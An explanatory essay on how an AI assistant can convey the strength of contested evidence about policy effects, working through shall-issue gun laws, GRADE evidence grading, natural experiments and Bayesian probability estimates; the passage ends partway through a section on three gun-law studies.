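# How AI assistants should convey the strength of evidence on disputed policy effects

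## What makes a policy question contested and how an answer can misstate it

People sometimes ask AI assistants whether a policy works, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment or whether a gun law saves lives. The evidence on many such questions is contested, meaning that competent researchers using defensible methods reach different conclusions. An assistant that reports every finding accurately can still mislead people about how strong the evidence is, so it has to convey both.

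The running example is whether shall-issue gun laws in the United States raise violent crime. These laws require officials to grant a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets set criteria, where officials might otherwise have discretion to refuse. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, only five states gave people a right to carry concealed weapons at the start of the 1980s. Many more followed. Legislators expected the new laws to deter criminals and help victims defend themselves, and researchers have argued for decades over whether they did. However, *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, gives RAND's top rating to the opposite conclusion, that the laws increase firearm violence.

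### A policy effect is a comparison with something nobody saw

A *policy effect* is the difference a policy makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. For a state that adopts a shall-issue law, the effect on violent crime five years later is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the state's violent-crime rate in that year and Y₀ is the rate it would have had in the same year without the law. The police can count the crimes that make up Y₁, but nobody can observe Y₀, the *counterfactual*, because the state did adopt the law. Every estimate of the effect therefore depends on an estimate of Y₀.

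Suppose, with invented figures, that violent crime falls from 400 to 380 offences per 100,000 people after the law takes effect, but would have fallen to 350 without it. The law raised the rate by 30, yet it would seem harmless to anyone who compared only the rates before and after.

An answer also needs to say which policy a law is being compared with. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* points out that researchers have largely grouped shall-issue laws with permitless carry, under which a person needs no permit. Moving from official discretion to shall-issue is a different change from dropping the shall-issue permit requirement, and an estimate that combines them may not be accurate for either.

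The cleanest way to estimate Y₀ would be to assign the law to states by lottery. The states that adopted it and those that didn't would then be alike on average in everything else, and any later gap between them would be due to the law or to chance. But legislatures don't adopt laws at random. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers can sometimes negotiate randomisation with policy makers at the planning stage, but it also lists the usual obstacles: ethics, the scale of a national or irreversible change, and politicians whose earlier commitments make an open experiment unattractive. A trial of state gun laws would also be small, because there are only fifty states.

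Researchers instead use a *natural experiment*, an event outside their control that leaves some people exposed to a policy and others not. In *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021) explain why this approach is appealing for reforms that are hard or impossible to manipulate experimentally, but acknowledge that the literature has no settled definition of the term. Scotland provided a clear example in 2018, when its government set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol and England did not. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries.

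The comparisons vary in strength. A simple before-and-after study uses last year's rate as Y₀, so it attributes the effects of anything else that changed to the law. An interrupted time series improves on this by projecting the trend from many earlier years, but it still has no comparison group. *Difference in differences* adds a comparison group. If crime fell from 400 to 380 in the invented state and from 410 to 360 in similar states without the law, the analyst assumes that crime in the adopting state would also have fallen by 50 without the law. It fell by only 20, so the analyst concludes that the law added 30. This result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. When no state or group of states is a convincing match, the analyst can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of places without the policy that tracks the adopter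 before adoption. Craig and colleagues warn that the quality of a synthetic control is not always easy to establish.

### Four things people disagree about

Some disputes are about plain facts. The Manhattan Institute mentions states whose right-to-carry status is disputed because of vague laws or court rulings, so two analysts can differ over which states to compare before either runs a regression. Similarly, researchers who define mass shootings differently get inconsistent counts and trends (RAND, 2026). Other factual disputes are about cause and effect. Smart, Morral and Schell (2021), in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, surveyed 173 researchers, advocates' nominees, commentators and congressional staff, and sorted them by the laws they favoured into a permissive class of 26 and a restrictive class of 147. The median permissive expert estimated that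 acquiring a gun cuts the owner's risk of dying by homicide by 25 per cent, while the median restrictive expert estimated that it raises the risk by 10 per cent.

Researchers who accept the same facts can still disagree about method. Two researchers with the same crime counts and adoption dates may choose different comparison states or years and arrive at different values of Y₀. These choices need not be dishonest. *Why do scientists disagree?* lists bias and incompetence among the possible causes of disagreement, but also methodological habits that scientists pick up from their training or field, and uncertainty in the world that no expert could remove. Researchers may also interpret the same result differently, which *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* describes as a more frequent cause of disagreement than data or methods. For example, one reader may take a noisy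 estimate slightly above zero as a warning, while another dismisses it.

The answer also depends on which outcomes count. Smart and colleagues asked experts about ten, including firearm homicides, property crime, legal defensive gun use, hunting, privacy and the right to bear arms. The choice matters even within homicide. If a law prevented 100 firearm homicides, the median permissive expert expected 25 additional killings by other means, and the median restrictive expert expected two. A study that counts only firearm deaths cannot show which estimate is closer.

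The last source of disagreement is values, which can divide people who all read the evidence correctly. Suppose everyone agreed that shall-issue laws raise violent crime by 3 per cent. One voter would want the laws repealed. Another would accept the increase so that people could defend themselves, and a third might hold that carrying a gun is a right, whatever the effect on crime.

Evidence can help resolve the first two kinds of dispute. Better records settle facts, and better study designs narrow the range of defensible methods. Evidence can also show how a policy affects each outcome people care about, but it cannot by itself determine which outcomes matter or how much, so it cannot by itself show that a shall-issue law is right or wrong.

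In *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement*, Heesen, Rubin and colleagues (2024) use a simulation to show how two people can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree. Both people receive two streams of evidence relevant to one yes-or-no decision. The true support for the policy is 0.7 in one stream and 0.2 in the other, and each person backs the policy if the weighted average exceeds 0.5. Someone who weights the streams equally gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 and votes no. Someone who gives the first stream nine-tenths of the weight gets 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65 and votes yes. More data only makes the disagreement firmer, and all one hundred simulated pairs finished on opposite sides. The model is deliberately simple, and Heesen and colleagues make no claim about how often real disputes resemble it. They argue that outsiders often cannot tell a faultless dispute from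 one in which somebody has misused the evidence, unless the parties show their reasoning.

There is some reason to think that values explain less of the disagreement over gun policy than people suppose. Smart and colleagues found that differing beliefs about effects accounted almost entirely for their two classes' differing opinions of the laws. Both classes most wanted to reduce firearm suicides and homicides. If that is right, research could shift opinions. But Smart and colleagues also say that experts may bend their estimates to fit the laws they already like. The survey also treated a threat to the right to bear arms as an effect to estimate, though part of the dispute is surely over what the right includes. On gun taxes and purchase limits, the two classes largely agreed about the measurable effects but still disagreed sharply about the policies.

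An assistant can answer "do shall-issue laws raise violent crime?" from research, but answering "should my state repeal its law?" also requires a premise about what the law is for. RAND includes such a premise when it advises states to consider repealing or amending stand-your-ground laws, which remove the duty to retreat before using deadly force, "as a strategy for reducing firearm homicides". A reader who ranks some other goal higher can accept the underlying finding without following the advice.

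### How an answer goes wrong

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the evidence. When someone can check the outcomes later, it has a stricter meaning: about 70 per cent of the claims a speaker makes with 70 per cent confidence should prove true. Nobody can look up the true effect of a shall-issue law, so for most policy effects only the looser test is available. An answer would clearly fail that test if it said, "Shall-issue laws are 99 per cent certain to have raised violent crime in every state that passed one," but most failures are less extreme.

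*False balance* presents two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. If RAND has judged the research correctly, it would be false balance to say, "Some researchers think shall-issue laws raise violent crime and others think they lower it, so it is a toss-up." *False consensus* presents a disputed finding as settled, as in "Researchers agree that shall-issue laws raise violent crime." An assistant that corrects hard for one of these faults drifts towards the other. Calling an answer falsely balanced also requires taking a position on which way the evidence leans, which is often what is in dispute.

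*Uniform hedging* is harder to spot because each sentence may be defensible on its own. It weakens claims with the same word or phrase, such as "may" or "probably", even when the evidence for them differs in strength. An answer might say, "Shall-issue laws may raise firearm violence, and bans on high-capacity magazines may reduce mass shootings." In 2023 RAND rated the evidence for the first claim "supportive", its highest grade, and the evidence for the second only "limited". Using "may" for both hides this difference from the reader.

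The remaining error is treating "no good evidence of an effect" as "evidence of no effect". An assistant makes this error if it says, "One study found no significant rise in violent crime after a state's shall-issue law, so the law did no harm." Whether that follows depends on what size of effect the study could have detected. If the plausible range for the change in crime ran from a 1 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise, the researchers would have good grounds for ruling out a large effect. If it ran from a 15 per cent fall to a 20 per cent rise, they would have learned very little, though both results count as "not significant".

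*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives a medical example of mistaking an inconclusive result for evidence of no difference. Researchers comparing two treatments for bleeding veins enrolled 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had shown that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference they thought worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. The same mistake delayed recognition of streptokinase and similar clot-dissolving drugs as treatments for heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials reached statistical significance, but the combined trials showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths.

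This error is easy to make in policy research because so much of the research is thin. *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022), a RAND commentary by Andrew Morral, who led the organisation's gun-policy project, explains that mass shootings are so rare, and vary so much from year to year, that researchers could miss even fairly strong effects of an assault-weapon ban. By January 2026 RAND's reviewers were drawing on 207 studies, up from 67 in their first edition, and still reported many areas without rigorous research. Nor does a lack of evidence show that an untested law probably works. Altman and Bland advise asking first whether anyone has studied the effect and then, if there are data, how large an effect the data can't rule out.

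### Why it matters that an assistant is answering

Newspaper columnists make all these mistakes too, but each makes them separately. A widely used assistant repeats its habits of wording in every conversation where the subject comes up, often with a reader who will not open the studies.

Only a minority of US adults use AI for political information, and estimates of how many depend on the question asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted on 24–28 September, in which 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which only 8 per cent said they were using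 chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. Pew's question left out people who only planned to use them, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither poll separately measured AI use for questions about whether policies work. Overall use is rising. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6 to 11 per cent of adults between 2024 and 2026, and use of AI-powered search results from 7 to 15 per cent. In the same survey, only 37 per cent said it was easy to know whether information is true.

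### Three views of what the assistant should do

One view is that the assistant should look up or work out a formal rating of the evidence and use the wording assigned to that rating. GRADE, for instance, is a widely used system that rates certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A second view is that the assistant should give a probability and a best estimate, such as how likely it is that shall-issue laws raise violent crime and by roughly how much. A third view is that the assistant should describe who disagrees and why, without giving a verdict.

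Advocates of grades, probabilities and accounts of both sides disagree about whether a rating system developed in medicine suits a field with hardly any randomised trials, and whether a probability means much when the result depends on which states the analyst chose for comparison. They also disagree about whether false balance is worse than false consensus, and whether the assistant or the person asking should draw the conclusion. Studies could measure what readers actually take from each of the three formats and whether current assistants can produce any of them reliably.

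## First view: let a formal grade of the evidence set the wording

An assistant that chooses its own hedges can sound confident about findings its user likes and doubtful about the rest. This would be hard to prove, because "may", "probably" and "there is some evidence" are all defensible on a disputed question. The case for a formal grade is that it removes this choice. Reviewers rate the evidence by a published procedure, and the assistant uses the sentence that a published table assigns to that rating, whoever is asking. If the research on a gun law and the research on a minimum wage receive the same rating, the assistant uses the same verb for both findings, even if one pleases the left and the other the right.

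A grade also gives critics something specific to dispute. Reviewers record why they lowered a rating, so someone who thinks the answer is too timid can challenge, say, the judgement that the studies were biased, rather than argue about tone. Without a shared scale, reviewers have used phrases such as "limited evidence", "insufficient evidence" and "no evidence to support", which Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, say can confuse readers. They also warn against reporting an effect without its certainty. One review found that waiving surgical fees nearly doubled the uptake of cataract surgery, but the evidence was of low certainty, and a reader told only about the increase would think the question was settled.

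The best-developed procedure is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 medical organisations use it, including the World Health Organization, according to the magazine Mother Jones. In 2025 the *BMJ* published Core GRADE, a seven-part restatement of the essentials led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University, who helped create the system.

### How reviewers arrive at a grade

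Reviewers begin by defining the question. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) tells them to specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. In the running example, these might be the residents of US states, a shall-issue law, a law that leaves permits to officials' discretion, and the rate of violent crime ten years later. The evidence on the same law may get a different grade if the comparison is permitless carry.

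Reviewers should also write down at this stage why results might vary between studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) recommends three or fewer such hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. It describes a review of when to start HIV treatment in patients who also had tuberculosis. The reviewers predicted that early treatment would do worse in patients with low immune-cell counts, but the results leaned the other way. Because their prediction was on record, they could not claim to have expected the opposite.

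Reviewers next choose a threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can ask whether there is any effect at all, which sets the threshold at zero, or whether the effect is big enough to matter. For the second question they need a *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that patients would perceive as important. The best estimate usually falls on one side of the threshold, and the grade expresses how certain reviewers are that the true effect lies on that side too. If the best estimate is smaller than the minimal important difference, they rate their certainty that the effect is unimportant.

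The threshold reviewers choose can change the grade. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 6 to 52. The whole range is above zero, so reviewers asking whether the drugs prevent any deaths have no reason to lower the rating for imprecision. Reviewers who set the minimal important difference at 10 deaths per 1,000 would lower it, because the range extends below 10, but those who set it at 5 would not.

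Randomised trials start at the level "high" and non-randomised studies at "low". *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) justifies the gap by *residual confounding*, meaning differences between the groups that remain after statistical adjustment. For example, states that pass shall-issue laws may differ from other states in ways that nobody measured and that adjustment therefore cannot remove.

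Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons. One is risk of bias, when flawed studies dominate the pooled result. Guyatt and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 55 or 65 per cent of the statistical weight, with an exception where the bias would have worked against the finding. Another is inconsistency, when studies differ by more than chance and the recorded hypotheses can't explain why. Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies, such as trials in adults when the question is about children (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 5*). For imprecision, reviewers lower the rating one level if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. For example, a lower steroid dose for patients with inflamed blood vessels prevented an estimated 21 deaths per 1,000, but the confidence interval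 ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more.

The remaining reason is publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals leave unwelcome results unpublished. The US drug regulator had 74 antidepressant trials on its register and judged 38 positive, of which 37 were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence. If the studies are otherwise sound, they consider adding one level when the intervention at least doubles or halves the risk, and two when it changes the risk more than fivefold, because unmeasured differences seldom produce gaps that large. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would raise the rating by one level. Reviewers may also rate up, though cautiously, when a larger dose brings a larger effect. Several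 studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. Older guidance, which BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* summarises, also allows rating up when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Each grade applies to the evidence on one outcome, so a law as a whole has no grade. Schünemann and Higgins, in the handbook of Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of health research, describe summary tables with a separate row for each of up to seven outcomes. For a gun law, the evidence on firearm homicides might be rated moderate and the evidence on defensive gun use very low.

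Reviewers can instead assess non-randomised studies with ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions), a questionnaire for comparing each study to an ideal trial. The revised version has three to eleven questions on each of seven sources of bias, and reviewers rate the risk from each source as low, moderate, serious or critical. Because the questionnaire already covers confounding, reviewers can start non-randomised studies at a high grade and lower it for the problems they find. Guyatt and colleagues expect both approaches to lead to the same grade. They also report that the questionnaire is slow to use, that users misunderstand its questions and that teams often applied its first version incorrectly.

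Many questions have evidence from both randomised trials and non-randomised studies. *GRADE Guidance 44* (Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, published online in November 2025) sets out four steps for such cases. Reviewers first rate the certainty of each type of evidence against chosen thresholds. Second, they check whether the two types give similar estimates. Third, they identify which weaknesses lowered each rating and whether one type makes up for the other's weaknesses. Finally, they decide whether to use one type or both.

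### From the grade to a sentence

Santesso and colleagues supply the wording. Their template combines the certainty of the evidence with the size of the effect. These are the forms for a policy that reduces something:

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
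| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

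Writers can replace "probably" with "likely", and "may" with "the evidence suggests". When certainty is very low, they may also state the direction of the effect if they add that the evidence is very uncertain. When a rating is on the border between two levels, they may use a sentence from either level.

Santesso and colleagues tested draft wordings in workshops and in a survey of 110 people. Of the 85 who answered a question about the principle, 84 agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. They agreed less about the words. For low-certainty evidence, 52 per cent rejected "likely" and 57 per cent rejected "suggests", though "suggests" stayed on the list. Some complained that "may" could equally mean "may not". Since 72 per cent of the respondents were specialists in review or guideline methods, the survey shows that the wording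 is tolerable to people who already know the system. Experiments are needed to find out how other readers understand it.

The size word is based on the best estimate, not the width of the interval, which has already affected the grade. Santesso and colleagues describe a hypothetical treatment that improves quality of life by 0.3 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 2.3, where a change of 1 point matters. They would write that the treatment "may have little to no effect". But the data are compatible with both an important benefit and an important harm, and a reader could easily take the sentence as evidence of no effect, the error that Altman and Bland described. An assistant that used the template would need to give the interval as well.

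GRADEpro, a program for making summary tables, can already fill in the template. It generates a sentence from the size and certainty that a reviewer enters, and the reviewer can then edit it. Santesso and colleagues advise against applying the wording automatically, because the result could be a list of monotonous statements. For an assistant that answers disputed questions, some monotony may be worth accepting, since the aim is to describe identical evidence in identical words.

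### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state wants to require people who have been out of work for six months to attend a twelve-week training course. Reviewers compare the course with ordinary help with job-hunting, and their main outcome is having a job a year later. Without the course, 40 people in every 100 would have one. Before looking at any results, the reviewers decide that 5 more people in work per 100 is the smallest gain that matters.

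Two small trials randomly assigned 400 people, half of them to training. A year later, 48 per cent of the trained group had jobs, against 40 per cent of the others. That is a gain of 8 per 100, with an interval from a loss of 2 to a gain of 18. Since 8 is above the threshold of 5 for an important effect, the reviewers rate their certainty that the course has an important benefit. They start the rating at high. They subtract one level for imprecision because the interval extends below 5, but not two, because it stops short of a loss of 5. They subtract another level for indirectness because both trials recruited volunteers, whereas the state plans to compel people, who may attend less and learn less. The final rating is low.

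Researchers have also compared five states that introduced compulsory courses with similar states that did not, and found a pooled rise in employment from 40 to 46 per 100. Evidence from such comparisons starts with a rating of low. Three of the studies, which carry 70 per cent of the weight in the pooled result, cover states that launched the course just as their economies were recovering, which would have raised employment anyway. The reviewers therefore lower the rating to very low. They have no grounds to raise it again, because the employment rate rose by a factor of only 1.15, far short of the doubling that could justify a higher rating.

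The estimates of 8 and 6 are similar, and the state comparisons cover compulsory courses, which the trials did not. A generous reviewer might conclude that compulsion makes little difference, restore the level that the trials lost for indirectness, and finish at moderate. A stricter reviewer would object that very-low-certainty evidence is too weak for this job. If the stricter view prevails, the grade is low, and an assistant would say:

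> A compulsory training course may increase employment among people who have been out of work for six months. In two small trials with volunteers, about 8 more people in every 100 had a job a year later, but the true figure could plausibly range from 2 fewer to 18 more.

The generous reviewer's version would say "probably increases". Earnings would need a separate rating and might well get a different verb.

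The threshold matters even more than that disagreement. If the reviewers had decided that only a gain of at least 10 per 100 was worth having, the best estimate of 8 would have fallen short, and they would have rated their certainty that the effect was *unimportant*. The grade would still be low, because the interval crosses 10 and the evidence is still indirect, but the reviewers would write that the course "may result in little to no difference" in employment, which is nearly the opposite message from the same data. Setting the threshold in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the result, but it is still a judgement about how much a job is worth to the people concerned. An assistant should therefore state the threshold and the estimate along with the verb.

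### A grade is not a recommendation

Certainty describes what is known about an effect, while the strength of a recommendation depends on whether the benefits of acting clearly outweigh the drawbacks, given the costs, the harms and what people value. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and, except in special circumstances, make conditional ones when certainty is lower. But neither determines the other. Reviewers could be highly certain that a training course puts one extra person per 100 into work and still advise against it because it costs too much. They could also suggest a cheap, voluntary course on low-certainty evidence.

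The special circumstances are common in public policy. *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines* (Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues, 2021) lists several in which strong advice may be reasonable despite low or very low certainty: life-threatening situations, a possible catastrophe, an uncertain benefit combined with a certain harm, and a choice between options that may work equally well when one is clearly cheaper or safer. The paper also shows how decision makers can recommend a policy more strongly than the research supports. In 2016 the United Nations called for unconditional cash payments to become the default form of help in disasters. A Cochrane review of these payments found no high-quality evidence, and all its studies concerned drought, which gives more warning than most disasters. Cash may still have been the right choice, because it is quick and easy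 to distribute, but an assistant that reported the UN's confidence as if it were the strength of the research would mislead its user.

### Can a law ever score above low?

The first serious objection to GRADE for policy questions is that research on laws seldom includes trials, so its rating starts at low and can easily drop to very low. Rating up doesn't help much. In the previous section's invented example, the evidence would move up one level only if studies showed that the shall-issue law raised violent crime from 350 to more than 700 offences per 100,000 people. Few people on either side of the debate expect an effect that large. If nearly every law is described with "may", the procedure produces the uniform hedging it was supposed to prevent.

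Hilton Boon and colleagues, including Guyatt, make a version of this complaint from inside the GRADE organisation. They point out that some natural experiments allocate people in a way that is "as good as" random and may be the best evidence a policy question will ever have, yet these studies generally start at the same level as any other observational study. They would like reviewers to be able to rate some interrupted time series as moderate. They also find that medical thresholds suit whole populations poorly. Most individuals would not notice a 1 per cent rise in violent crime, but in a state with ten million people and a rate of 400 per 100,000, it would mean 400 more offences a year.

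GRADE's defenders reply that the rules already allow non-randomised evidence to reach high certainty. Hilton Boon and colleagues report that the GRADE Working Group had asked since its inception for a workable way to rate interrupted time series higher but had not received one. Low certainty is also normal in medicine. Mother Jones cites a study of American Academy of Pediatrics guidelines in which only 10.6 per cent of treatment recommendations rested on the highest-quality evidence. If research on laws is weak, "may" is the correct word, even if repeating it becomes dull.

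This answers the charge that the scale is unfair better than the charge that it is useless. A reader comparing two laws wants to know which has the better evidence, and a scale that places most laws on its bottom two levels does little to show that. RAND uses a separate set of labels for its gun-law reviews. A reviewer who stays with GRADE could start from ROBINS-I, so that an unusually clean natural experiment might lose only one level. The reviewer could also report the reasons for each rating, which often differ even when the grades match.

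### Do reviewers reach the same grade?

A public procedure loses much of its appeal if two careful teams can apply it to the same studies and get different answers. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found low agreement between people using RoB 2, Cochrane's standard tool for judging bias in trials, and that review teams use different thresholds to separate low from high risk. One review of red and processed meat counted a study as high-risk if it failed two of seven items. A review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures, which used a version of the same checklist, required three failures out of eight. A study with two failures would therefore be rated high-risk in the meat review but not in the drug review. Guyatt and colleagues consider a limit of one or two failures reasonable and anything above that questionable, but they doubt that anyone will establish the right number.

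Some of the discretion is deliberate. The GRADE team tells users, on its question-and-answer page for Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people making them. When a reviewer complained that GRADE was forcing too high a rating on a single trial with hardly any events, the team replied that if the rating seems too high, the reviewer has misapplied the system, and it listed several ways to lower the rating. Another user asked about trials in which a treatment cut deaths by 12 per cent, with an interval from a 25 per cent cut to a 13 per cent rise. The team advised subtracting two levels for imprecision if nothing else was wrong, but perhaps only one if another problem had already lowered the rating and the overall result would otherwise look too harsh.

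This advice makes sense in a clinic, where experienced judgement may catch what a checklist misses, but it fits less well with the argument for grading politically disputed evidence. If reviewers may adjust the steps until the total matches their overall impression, a reviewer who dislikes a law can adjust them to suit that dislike, perhaps without noticing. Formal grading still has the advantage of recording the adjustment. In the training example, anyone can see that the choice between "may" and "probably" depended on whether the state comparisons offset the trials' reliance on volunteers, and can judge that point alone. An assistant would do better to quote a grade that a named review team has published, with its reasons, than to work out its own during a conversation. Where two teams disagree, it should say so. Only testing can show whether a language model can assign, or even report,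 grades reliably.

### When "low certainty" becomes a political weapon

In 2025 a dispute over youth gender medicine showed how researchers can lose control of the way their evidence grades are used. Researchers at McMaster, including Guyatt, had carried out systematic reviews of treatments such as puberty blockers and hormones. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), which is known for questioning the safety and efficacy of these treatments, funded the work, according to *A Fight Over Evidence-Based Medicine And Gender Affirming Care*, in the epidemiologist gidmk's newsletter. In the review of hormone therapy, Miroshnychenko, Ibrahim and colleagues reported considerable uncertainty and could not rule out either benefit or harm. Dopp, Peipert and colleagues at RAND had similarly rated the evidence as low or very low for every outcome they examined in *Interventions for Transgender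 and Gender-Expansive Youth* (2024).

Opponents of the treatments used the McMaster reviews to argue for restrictions. Mother Jones reports that Justice Clarence Thomas cited Guyatt's work in his concurrence in *Skrmetti*, where the US Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on such treatment for minors. It also reports that a chapter of a critical report from the US health department is based on the reviews. On 14 August 2025 Guyatt and four colleagues published a statement objecting to this use. They called it "profoundly misguided" to treat care based on low-certainty evidence as bad care. Gender Clinic News' *Activist-biased medicine?* critically quotes a passage in which they wrote that "it is unconscionable to forbid clinicians from delivering gender-affirming care", and that respect for patients' autonomy matters most when certainty is low.

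SEGM rejected the accusation. It said that McMaster had produced no evidence of SEGM misusing the reviews, that SEGM had not influenced their conclusions, and that outside pressure had shaped the statement. Student activists had pressured the university by campaigning against its links with SEGM. Guyatt told Mother Jones that the activists were "extremist" but that he was glad of the nudge to reconsider his responsibilities. Singal, a critical journalist, interviewed Guyatt for *The Disaster At McMaster Part 2*, whose headline quotation described people involved as "terrified" and "traumatized".

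Guyatt is right about what the grade means. "Low-quality evidence doesn't mean it doesn't work. It means we don't know," The Advocate reported him as saying. He has been consistent, also criticising two professional associations for strongly recommending treatment on low-quality evidence. But the critics also have a point, because the ratings alone don't show that bans are unconscionable. That claim also depends on how much weight to give the autonomy of patients who are minors, and on who should bear the risk when nobody knows whether a treatment helps or harms. Guyatt regards respect for patients' values as part of evidence-based medicine, but a legislator who wants firmer evidence before allowing a treatment can accept every rating in the reviews and still disagree with him. The pressure on the researchers doesn't refute their statement, though it is a good reason to judge the statement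 by its arguments rather than the eminence of its signatories.

An assistant can make this kind of misuse harder by explaining the grade whenever it uses one. If the evidence that a shall-issue law raises violent crime is graded low-certainty, the assistant should add that the low grade is not evidence that the law is safe, rate any claimed benefit separately, and leave open whether a state should wait for better research before acting.

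## Second view: give a best estimate and a probability

A legislator who asks an assistant about a shall-issue law has to vote on the bill, and rejecting it is also a decision. Suppose a programme costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if it worked. It is worth trying if its chance of working is above 20 per cent (20 ÷ 100). A legislator given only a label such as "low certainty" can't tell whether that chance is 15 per cent or 90.

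On the second view, the assistant should give a best estimate, a range, and the probability that the policy moved the outcome in a particular direction. In the invented training example, the trials' estimate of 8 more people in work per 100 (from 2 fewer to 18 more) was reported as "may increase". If chance were the only source of error and there were no prior expectation about the effect, those figures would imply a 94 per cent probability that training helped the volunteers, but "may" would also fit a probability of 55 per cent.

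Probabilities also avoid the reversal at the end of that example, where raising the threshold from 5 to 10 turned "may increase" into "may result in little to no difference". From the same figures, an assistant can report a 72 per cent chance of a gain of at least 5 and a 35 per cent chance of a gain of at least 10 without seeming to contradict itself. It would still have to lower both probabilities because the state plans to compel people to attend, and deciding by how much takes the same kind of judgement as subtracting a GRADE level.

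### How prior beliefs change the estimate

Analysts usually calculate such probabilities with Bayesian methods. They start with a *prior*, which describes how likely different effect sizes seemed before the new study, and combine it with the study's result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study finds a 14 per cent rise in violent crime after a shall-issue law, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. (The standard error measures how far chance typically throws an estimate off.) A sceptic's prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, so the sceptic was about 95 per cent sure that the law changed crime by less than 10 per cent either way. The weight on the study is

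5² ÷ (5² + 6²) = 25 ÷ 61 = 0.41

and the new estimate is 0.41 × 14, or about 5.7 per cent. Its standard deviation is √0.41 × 6, or about 3.8. The estimate is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above zero, which corresponds to a 93 per cent chance that the law raised crime. Someone with a looser prior, with a standard deviation of 10, gives the study a weight of 100 ÷ 136 = 0.74. That person's estimate is 10.3 per cent, with a 98 per cent chance of a rise.

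| Belief before the study | Estimated rise | Chance of any rise | Chance of a rise above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation at all | 14.0% | 99% | 93% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 10 | 10.3% | 98% | 85% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 5 | 5.7% | 93% | 58% |
| Centred on a 5% fall, standard deviation 5 | 2.8% | 77% | 28% |

Even the person in the last row, who expected the law to deter crime, now thinks it probably increased crime. These people mostly disagree about the size of the effect. In a television debate, they might sound as though they disagreed about whether the law was harmful. An assistant could show how much common ground they have by asking each of them how large they think the effect was.

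More data would bring the estimates closer together. If a larger study found the same 14 per cent with a standard error of 3, the estimates in the middle two rows would become 12.8 and 10.3 per cent, and the gap between them would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.5. In the simulation by Heesen and colleagues, more data only made people firmer in their disagreement, because they gave different weights to different kinds of evidence. The same can happen here if someone distrusts the study's design. A critic might think that bias could easily have shifted the result by 8 points in either direction. Combining that with the standard error gives √(6² + 8²) = 10, and the sceptic's estimate falls to 2.8 per cent, with a 73 per cent chance of a rise. This doubt about bias lowers the probability by 20 points, whereas switching between the two priors centred on zero changed it by only five.

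### Probabilities for three gun laws

Schell, Cefalu and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws*, applied this approach to three kinds of real laws: right-to-carry laws, stand-your-ground laws and child-access-prevention laws, the last of which penalise people for storing a handgun where a minor can get it. They measured all firearm deaths, including suicides, so the results do not directly answer the question about violent crime. For the six years after a state adopted a law, they compared its year-to-year changes in deaths with those in states that did not adopt it.

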